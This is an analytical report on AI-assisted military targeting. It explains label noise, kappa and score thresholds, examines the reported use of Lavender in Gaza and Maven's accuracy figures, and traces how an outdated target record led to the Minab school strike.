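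Since the award, a memorandum of 9 March 2026 has moved responsibility for running the Maven Smart System from NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). The labels mainly serve Maven's automated target recognition, which is one of the feeds into the Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the two. Manson told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for NGA's own Maven, though she meant to check. The people who run the labelling may therefore work for a different organisation from those who hear users complain about false detections.

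### How far labellers agree

Label noise means wrong or inconsistent labels in a data set. Project managers often lack a correct answer to check against, so they have two people label the same images and measure how often the two agree. When the object is rare, the simple percentage of matching labels overstates how well the labellers are doing, because two people who label nearly everything "other" will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a launcher.

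Cohen's kappa, which the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 1,000 vehicles.

| | Ben: launcher | Ben: other |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: launcher** | 40 | 30 |
| **Ana: other** | 30 | 900 |

They agree on 940 of the 1,000, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.94. Each used the label "launcher" for 7% of the vehicles. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "launcher" for 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of the vehicles and "other" for 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the sum of these, about 0.87. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two labellers achieved:

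κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two labellers agreed on 94% of the vehicles, but on only 40 of the 100 that at least one of them called a launcher. If each labeller had called half the vehicles launchers, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

A low kappa can have several causes besides careless work. The pictures may be too blurred for anyone to tell what they show, or the labelling guide may be vague. Appen's managers could find only an Italian-to-Somali dictionary, and had to standardise the spelling of Somali. Otherwise, two transcribers who understood a recording perfectly could have spelled the same word differently.

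A high kappa also does not mean that the labels are right. If the guide wrongly tells labellers to treat any lorry with a long boom as a launcher, Ana and Ben may both label every crane as a launcher. A third labeller using the same guide would not reveal this common-cause error.

### Random and systematic mislabelling

If labellers mistakenly label 10% of 1,000 pictures of crane lorries as launchers through lapses of attention, the errors will be spread across all kinds of picture. About nine in ten labels for any given view of a crane lorry will be correct, so a well-trained system will still classify it as a lorry, though with less confidence than it should. Training on more pictures with the same error rate will help the system make that classification more consistently.

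Suppose instead that the labellers get every picture right except those of cranes with the boom lowered, which make up 10% of the set and which they always label as launchers. The overall error rate is still 10%, but every label on these crane pictures is wrong, so the system learns to report them as launchers. More pictures from the same labellers will only make the system more confident in this error.

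Random mistakes can do serious damage too if the object is rare. In a collection of 100,000 lorry images and 500 launcher images, labellers might label every launcher correctly but mislabel 1% of the lorries as launchers. The "launcher" pile would then hold 1,500 images, of which 1,000 show lorries. Developers often balance a rare category by taking equal numbers from each pile. If they took all 1,500 "launchers" and 1,500 "lorries", the training set would contain 2,500 images of lorries, 40% of them labelled "launcher". An auditor who checked the labels before the balancing would have found only about 1% of them wrong.

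Systematic mistakes are also harder to catch in testing. Developers commonly set aside part of the labelled data as a test set. If the same people labelled it from the same guide, the test can count "launcher" as the correct answer for a lorry with its crane lowered, and "lorry" as an error.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the labels in ten of the most widely used test sets. They used software to flag suspicious labels and asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On the images whose labels they corrected, smaller models often beat larger ones that had scored better by the original labels. The larger models had apparently become better at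 reproducing the labellers' systematic mistakes. Most of those pictures are far clearer than a vehicle in drone video, so the percentages do not apply to military data. But the study shows that a buyer who picks the system with the highest score may be choosing the one that best copies the errors in the test set.

### Places missing from the data

Even perfect labels cannot help a system recognise something that appears in none of its training pictures. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that Maven's first models had originally been trained on scenes far removed from war, such as weddings, and could recognise cake tiers and bridal veils. During operations, the models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, and operators stopped using them.

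The software improved in the desert, where most of the footage came from, but then failed elsewhere. In the Philippines, the background was largely green, the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the software could not recognise objects in snow. It also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made it useless for assessing damage after a strike. The labellers may have had no category for wrecks, or the developers may have had too few pictures of them, but Manson does not say which.

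The Pentagon has since tried to collect data before it needs them, and in 2023 it began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the team building a submarine-hunting algorithm drew on port cameras, infrared systems and pictures of buoys and dhows as well as warships. The pictures of dhows matter because a system trained only on images of warships cannot learn how fishing or trading boats differ from them.

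More labelled images will not close every gap in what a system can recognise. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the tracking of a ship. Labelling images with droplets on them might help, but so would a second lens. Her Pentagon contacts were prepared to accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. If they are right, gaps in the data matter most in cities.

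### Civilians and protected emblems

Military footage shows much more fighting than ordinary life. Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, warns that data without enough variety may lead a system to single out members of an ethnic group or to treat all civilian men as fighters. She also suggests that enemy fighters' misuse of one school bus or ambulance could lead a system to treat all such vehicles as legitimate targets. She offers no documented case of either error. One misused ambulance among thousands of ordinary ones would probably change little. The danger is greater if the developers have pictures of only ten ambulances and eight come from reports of misuse, which could easily happen when intelligence staff save the pictures that interest them.

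The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and aid organisations use many other logos. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* says that these markings "appear to be absent from training sets" for military systems, or that the systems treat them as background. Testers therefore do not check whether a system recognises them. The article adds that the US Defense Department has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. A system trained on military patterns may even pick out relief missions, because aid workers also travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, use guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups.

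The claim about the training sets is an inference, because the data are secret and the article cites no documents showing what is in them. Its examples are also weak evidence. It describes a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 and an Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023, both on civilian cars loaded with water jugs. The article suggests that software built to spot car bombs may have proposed the targets, but it acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how they were selected. People looking at the same video could have made the same mistake without software.

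The proposed remedies do not depend on those cases. Just Security proposes that the Pentagon add pass-or-fail tests, which a system would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before deployment, commanders would have to confirm that testers had checked the system against local aid groups and civilian conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross would convene a group to set standards for training data. These measures are cheap compared with most changes to a weapons programme, and the Pentagon would at least learn from a failed test what its systems cannot detect.

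The benefit of labelling protective emblems depends on whether the sensor can detect them. A red cross one metre wide is only two pixels wide in an image with half-metre pixels, so no labeller could reliably mark it. Radar does not show paint. *A next generation protective emblem* notes that a protected site can also identify itself with lights, radio signals or radar beacons, and software could use these where an image is too coarse to show the emblem.

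Enemy fighters may also misuse emblems, as Just Security acknowledges, although this does not remove the duty to protect those who display them honestly. A more difficult problem is that reviewers who get used to a warning whenever the software finds an emblem may take the absence of a warning to mean that a building may be attacked. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays an emblem, so the tests and the labelling guide would need to include unmarked clinics and ambulances.

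### Whether labels are easier to correct than analysts

Human analysts can have versions of all these faults. An analyst who trained on desert footage may also misread a jungle, and may habitually mistake lowered cranes for launchers without any colleague noticing. However, an auditor can inspect and correct a system's labels, but not the impressions an analyst has built up over many years. The auditor can pull out every image tagged "launcher", relabel any cranes and have the developers retrain the system.

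Maven's experience in Ukraine partly supports the argument. After detection scores collapsed, the team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its vendors retrain the algorithms. The scores then began to recover. But Manson stresses that this took time, which an army may not have much of in the opening days of a war. The failure was also easy to notice, because the software was missing tanks that everyone knew were there. It is harder to find an error in which the system labels a crane as a launcher with high confidence.

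A supervisor can also test human analysts on pictures with known answers, record their mistakes and retrain them. Armed forces may not do this often enough. Maven's team struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

The stronger reason for caution is that one wrong line in a labelling guide can affect every unit that uses the software. An analyst's habit affects only the images that analyst sees, and a colleague with different habits may catch the mistake. Correcting the guide will not fix the software units already have until developers have retrained the model and replaced the old copies, some of which are now inside weapons, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

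## Scores, thresholds and test results

A targeting system trained on labelled data scores each new vehicle or person on how similar they are to the examples labelled as targets. Somebody must choose the score above which a box appears on an analyst's screen or a name goes on a list. Lowering this threshold takes seconds and needs no new software, but it can multiply the number of civilians on the list.

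### From data to a score

To score people, developers start with features, such as whether someone shares a group chat with a known fighter or has recently changed phones. During training, the program gives more weight to features that are much more common among fighters than among other people. A simple system adds up the weights. If the group chat counts for 30 points, a new phone for 15 and a recent move for 10, a man with all three gets a score of 55. More complex systems combine the features in ways that nobody can write as a short sum, but they still produce one number. Image software does something similar with patterns of pixels.

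A score of 80 means an 80% chance that someone is a fighter only if about 80 of every 100 people with that score are fighters. The way developers train a system can easily make its scores misleading. Suppose they used equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and that in this mixture a score of 80 did mean 80%, or four fighters for every civilian. In a territory with 30,000 fighters among a million adults, there are about 32 civilians for each fighter instead of one. The ratio at a score of 80 therefore falls from 4:1 to 4:32, and the real chance is about 11%. Developers can correct for this if they have a good estimate of how many fighters there are.

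### What share of the list is wrong

Engineers use two measures to describe how well a system does at a given threshold. Precision here means the share of reported targets that are real, not how close a bomb lands to its aim point. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall.

In the same invented territory, 30,000 of the million adults are fighters. A system finds 90% of the fighters, or 27,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 970,000 adults, it adds 9,700 civilians. The list then has 36,700 names, and about 26% of them are wrong. To reduce that share to about 10%, the system could wrongly flag only 0.3% of the civilians, or 2,910 people. Civilians so outnumber fighters that even a very small error rate among them puts many civilians on the list.

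This second system is 99.4% accurate, because it classifies all but 5,910 of the million adults correctly. A system that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate by the same measure, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

The next table shows what might happen if somebody moved the second system's threshold up or down from 80.

| Threshold | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Share of the list that is wrong |
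|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 (60% of all fighters) | 485 | 3% |
| 80 | 27,000 (90%) | 2,910 | 10% |
| 70 | 29,100 (97%) | 19,400 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 2,100 fighters and 16,490 civilians, so nearly nine in ten of the people added are civilians. The 40% figure for the whole list doesn't show this, because the list still includes the easier cases that met the old threshold. An officer who knows that the old list was 90% right would be badly mistaken to assume that the added names are about as accurate.

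There is a standard rule for choosing a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a person is a fighter, *M* the harm of missing a fighter and *C* the harm of listing a civilian. Listing the person does less expected harm than leaving him off when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If listing a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, only people with at least a 90% chance of being fighters belong on the list. Every threshold implies such a ratio, though officials may not want to write it down. Someone who knowingly moves the threshold in the table from 80 to 70 accepts about eight more civilians on the list for each extra fighter.

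*C* depends on what happens to the list next. If analysts spend hours on each name before anyone proposes an attack, a false positive mainly wastes their time and invades someone's privacy. If aircraft bomb the people on the list at home, a false positive kills a civilian and perhaps his family. A threshold that is reasonable for the first use can therefore be indefensible for the second, even with the same software and scores.

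### Lavender

Much of the public argument about Lavender is over which of these two uses it had. The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published on 3 April 2024. It draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had worked with AI-generated targets. As Fortune (2024) noted at the time, outsiders could not verify what they said.

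According to the officers, the army had previously allowed attacks on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each one, intelligence staff manually cross-checked the evidence of his role, found his house and established when he was in it. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so there was no list of them.

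+972 Magazine reports that developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Four of the magazine's sources said it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer, "B.", said 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed all the time with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

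At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use, and officers said they were in effect told to treat its output as an order and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.

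The sample was sensible because the staff drew it from the system's real wartime output, which is better than most laboratory tests, and used it to measure the share of the list that was right. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, that is 3,700 people. The Lieber Institute at West Point likewise writes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Chance alone adds some uncertainty, since with a sample of 300, a result of 90% is compatible with a true figure between about 87% and 93%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

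The larger doubt is what the checkers counted as correct. The source who complained about civil-defence workers in the training data had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and also trained the system on data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He worried that this made the system more likely to pick out people with civilian patterns of communication. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker on Hamas's payroll as a correct result. "Affiliation with Hamas" is also a wider category than membership of its military wing.

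Checkers could also miss errors that came from the phone data. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A checker who read the original owner's file would see a Hamas member and mark the case as correct, even though a civilian now carried the phone.

B. said that on days without enough targets, when superiors shouted for more, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the list filled with police officers and civil-defence personnel. As the invented example shows, names just below an old threshold can be wrong far more often than those above it. A 90% result from one sample therefore does not apply to lists made later with a lower threshold or a broader definition, unless somebody checked them again. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary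 from the London defence think tank RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

The pressure for more targets seems to have come from the top. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites a Yedioth Ahronoth newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. The essay is a polemic against the war, and the exchange does not show that anyone ordered a lower threshold for Lavender, but it fits what B. said about the demands on his unit.

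B. said the remaining human check on junior suspects took him about 20 seconds per person. He mainly used the voice to confirm that the person was a man, because the military wings have no women. This could reveal that a suspect's phone had passed to his wife, but not that it had passed to his brother.

Two of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in war, so the army had to accept the margin of error. The other, B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point, since a score at least treats similar people alike, whatever the mood of the officer on duty. But the people who chose the threshold belonged to the same grieving army, and lowering it affected everyone in Gaza whose score was near it.

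Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak reject this statistical reasoning. According to the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), their analysis found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target. Analysts working by hand also make mistakes, and no army has published how many, but if more checking was feasible, the law required it even for a list that was 90% right.

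It is also uncertain how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. B. said "we took out thousands of people". Another officer, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. That timing is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates.

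### The military's denial and the Washington Post's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes nearly all of this. It told The Guardian, which reported the story alongside +972, that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. It says that a trained analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides on the strike.

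Much of this statement describes rules, while the officers described what people did, so both could be accurate. But the claim about prediction conflicts with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained. In it, the head of the data-science centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, while stressing that people make the decisions. The tool may not have been Lavender, but it did predict who was a militant. Unless the army had stopped using such tools by April 2024, its reply to The Guardian was wrong. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

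The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024. Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of them confirmed that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. They said a score could rise if someone was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. (The two investigations may share some sources, since both protected their identities.)

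The Post reported that human review of a target from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. It also reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. But a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male.

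In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) rely on the Post article to call the report of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They see the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours shows that 20 seconds was not the general practice. But its reports of strikes with no corroboration, or with only a check that the target was male, match what B. described for junior suspects. Together, the two articles suggest that review varied widely between units, weeks and kinds of target. The claim about commanders is better supported, because in both accounts people decided how much checking to drop.

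The 20 seconds also covered only part of the decision. The argument revived when Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, introduced their documentary of testimony from Israeli personnel about the killing of civilians in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* replied that even in B.'s account, a strike was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage" after the check on the man. This is correct, but that examination estimates how many neighbours a bomb will kill and cannot show that the man himself is a civilian.

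A staff shortage does not fully explain the short checks either. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. If 100 of them had only checked names, each working eight hours a day, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 people in a little over two days, or an hour on each in about six and a half weeks.

### Maven's accuracy figures

Public accuracy figures for Maven, the American system, are few and old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven's software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, the software's accuracy fell below 30%.

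It is unclear what these percentages measure. If the software found 60 of every 100 tanks, its users would miss many targets but might rarely see a false one. If 60 of every 100 boxes marked "tank" contained a tank, users would have to reject the other 40, and a tired user might accept some of them. The gap between people and software was large either way.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Maven's developers have since retrained and replaced its models. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy rate. More recent accounts mostly describe speed, staffing and the number of users. For example, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven. The corps used it to run targeting with about twenty people. Kahn and colleagues compare this to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more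 than 2,000 support staff for similar performance, but staff numbers don't measure how many of the targets were real.

### Why a test result may not hold in the field

An early demonstration of the software was held at Fort Liberty in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), an AI program scanned satellite images, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and asked soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The demonstration showed that the parts worked together, but it could not show how often the software would mistakenly propose a tractor as a target where tractors are common.

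Test results can mislead if real targets are more common in the test than in use. Suppose a system finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for tanks. On a test set of 500 tanks and 500 trucks, it reports 450 tanks correctly and 25 trucks wrongly, so 95% of its reports are right. The same system is then used on a road where 50 of 10,000 vehicles are tanks. It finds 45 of them but also reports about 500 other vehicles, so only about 8% of its reports are right. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but tanks are much rarer on the road. The testers may have included so many tanks because a small number would have made their measurement of recall unreliable.

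War also changes how people behave. Frequent changes of phone and address may be useful signs of a militant in peacetime, when most civilians keep both for years. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Families who fled changed address at once, and one of +972's sources said that in war Palestinians change phones "all the time". If the scoring still treated these changes as signs of a militant, the evacuation order would have raised the scores of civilians who obeyed it. The army's sample check came about a week after the order, so it may have caught some of this effect, but not the effect of later displacement. Fighters who suspect that their phones are being used to identify them can also stop carrying them, which leaves a larger share of civilians among the people who show the old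 pattern.

In other cases, the number that people compare with the threshold measures the wrong thing. The Post describes a program that estimated civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, a building got a green light, and the case could go to a commander. A soldier who used it objected that it ignored phones that were off or out of power, and children who had none. If half the people still there had no working phone, a reading of 25% would mean half the residents had stayed. The figure was also an average for the district, so it could not show whether a particular building was full.

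### Who decides that a system is good enough

In a conventional purchase, buyers and testers are supposed to settle this before any unit receives the system. As the officers describe it, the decision about Lavender was made in several steps, at successively lower ranks. The army approved general use after the sample check, and units then lowered the threshold on slow days. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that people at high levels did not make such decisions.

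A system's intended use determines how good it has to be. Under the IDF's published rules, Lavender only directs an analyst's attention, so it is good enough if it does that better than the alternatives, and a list that is 10% wrong could be very useful. If its output is treated as an order, the next step will not catch the 10% who were wrongly listed. The officers' account suggests that the army moved from the first use to the second on the basis of one test. Commanders learned from the test roughly how many errors to expect, and they accepted that number.

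A sounder procedure could still be fast. Commanders could set the largest share of wrong names they will accept before seeing any results, and have analysts check a fresh sample whenever someone changes the threshold, the model or the definition of a target. The analysts should take extra names from just above the threshold, where most errors are likely to be. At one hour per name, a sample of 300 takes about 38 shifts, which a centre with 300 staff could complete in a day or two.

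Sampling becomes less practical when the tolerable error rate is very low, because the sample has to be large. If analysts check 300 names and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 370 people on a list of 37,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 names without finding an error. If the tolerable rate is low enough, it is simpler to check everyone on the list.

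Commanders also need to know which targets came from a system with a known error rate. The Post reports that Israeli intelligence summaries did not show senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports knew the difference. An internal audit had found one of the language-processing tools less accurate than a human officer, but commanders could not tell from the summaries which items to doubt for that reason.

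## Target records and the Minab school strike

When the target is a building, such as a factory or a naval base, targeting software may take it from a database in which an analyst has already recorded what it is, so the software has nothing to recognise. If that record is wrong, the software will propose the wrong building even when it works correctly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. US records still listed the site as military.

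### How analysts make and keep a target record

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the main US target database. The database holds thousands of potential enemy locations, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current.

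In *Defense Intelligence* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, distinguishes three roles around the database. Contributors supply source material such as satellite images and intercepted signals, and producers turn it into official records. Consumers, such as planners at a combatant command, use the records, often through other software. Only certain organisations may write or change the records in a given field. This keeps careless edits out, but an analyst who notices that a building has changed may have to persuade someone elsewhere to correct its entry.

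To judge how current a target record is, a planner needs to know when an analyst wrote it, when someone last reviewed it, and when the evidence behind it dates from. A record reviewed last month against a 2014 photograph looks current if the planner's screen shows only the review date.

Records also go out of date without anybody making a mistake. Suppose that 1% of the buildings in a database change use each year, a figure invented for illustration. If nobody rechecks the records, the share still correct after *t* years is 0.99ᵗ, so after ten years about 96 of every 1,000 are wrong. If analysts recheck each record every two years, about 10 in 1,000 are wrong at any given time. Few of the changed buildings will have become schools, but old evidence is still a good reason to distrust a list as a whole, even if analysts can't tell from its age which entries are wrong.

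Staff at the command that will carry out the attack take entries from the database and set the coordinates. Lawyers review the proposal, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. According to The New York Times (2026), officers at the command are responsible for checking the data DIA sends them and should update old data with newer satellite imagery.

Target vetting, which checks the intelligence itself, is optional under US doctrine, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation of the Minab strike, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

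### MIDB, MARS and the 2020 audit

DIA's database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, according to The Decoder. GAO found in 2020 that MIDB relied heavily on people to update records by hand and lacked the capacity for all the information forces needed. It also contained no publicly available information, although maps and business listings are often the easiest way to find out that a building is a school. Hundreds of other military tools connect to MIDB, so one outdated entry can appear in many of them. The Los Angeles Times reported that some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

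In 2018 DIA began to develop a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS. DIA wants MARS to take in images, text, signals and public sources automatically, and to help analysts detect anomalies. It released a basic version of the first part, which covers infrastructure, in May 2020. DIA planned only limited improvements to MIDB in the meantime, so every delay to MARS left the armed forces relying on an old system for longer.

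The programme's head expected MARS to be fully operational in early 2026 and MIDB to be retired afterwards, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. The war with Iran began around that time. After the strike, the Los Angeles Times described the transition as years behind schedule.

GAO's 2020 audit described MIDB's weaknesses but did not assess whether the existing records were accurate. Its one recommendation was that DIA should make a proper plan for consulting the organisations that would use MARS. The Decoder is therefore only partly right to present the audit as an early warning.

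Two of the risks they listed are still relevant to Minab. DIA intended to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MARS, but it was unclear how anyone would check the changes in time. DIA also wanted to automate much of the work with immature technology, and might struggle to validate the algorithms in a way analysts could understand.

The first of these problems is the opposite of MIDB's. Limiting who can edit a record can keep correct observations out, while letting many people edit it can let wrong ones in. DIA could let any analyst add a visible note questioning a record but allow only the responsible agency to change the classification.

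### What happens when software uses an old record

During the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to The Washington Post. Suppose the software starts from an entry that lists a building as part of a naval base. If the commander has made Iran's navy a priority, the building will rank high, and its coordinates may be exact to within a few metres. Both results are reasonable if the entry is correct, but neither calculation involves checking that it is.

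A language model that summarises the building's file has the same limitation if every document in the file repeats the old description. So does a human reviewer who opens the same record, so this is a common-cause error. A person or a program can catch it only by comparing the record with an independent source, such as a recent image or a public map. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told The Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

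Lawfare warns that AI produces bad results from bad data at unprecedented speed and scale, and gives people too much confidence in those results. The same systems can also spread a correction quickly. If someone had reclassified the Minab school building in the database, every target list later drawn from that database would have left it out.

### The strike and the number of dead

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After hearing that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many children were still there when the missiles hit. A provincial governor put the attack at around 10:45, but a father and an injured teacher put it at about 11:20.

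Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next to the school on the day the school was hit, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Donald Trump has suggested several times, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The Associated Press reports that the group's upper estimate is 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156, a figure that includes a six-month-old fetus.

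Iranian state media reported the highest count, at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. State media may have mistaken the early total of 168 dead for a count of children alone. The figure of 157 is the best supported because Airwars has published the names.

### The unreleased review

Most of what the public knows about the American side of the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously. One unnamed official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. An officer from outside Central Command, the US headquarters running the war, submitted a first version of the findings in April.

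On 19 May, the head of Central Command said publicly that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not released the report or announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

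DIA analysts would normally also have fully reviewed the satellite images and other intelligence after such a strike. Nobody had ordered this review by early July, three sources told CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*). One of them said the Pentagon "was in damage control". A US official instead told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the usual review because DIA and other agencies might share the blame. That is a fair reason to keep DIA from judging its own work, but it doesn't explain why the findings are still secret.

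### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images show that in 2013 the school building was part of a compound belonging to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers nearby disappeared and three public entrances opened. The walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. The Washington Post found that a wall was built in 2015 and separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. By the time of the strike, the site had looked like a school from above for about nine years.

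According to the Los Angeles Times, an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who develop targets did not know about it. CNN and Bloomberg also reported that the observation never reached the database. The four news organisations may share some sources, but no official has publicly contradicted them.

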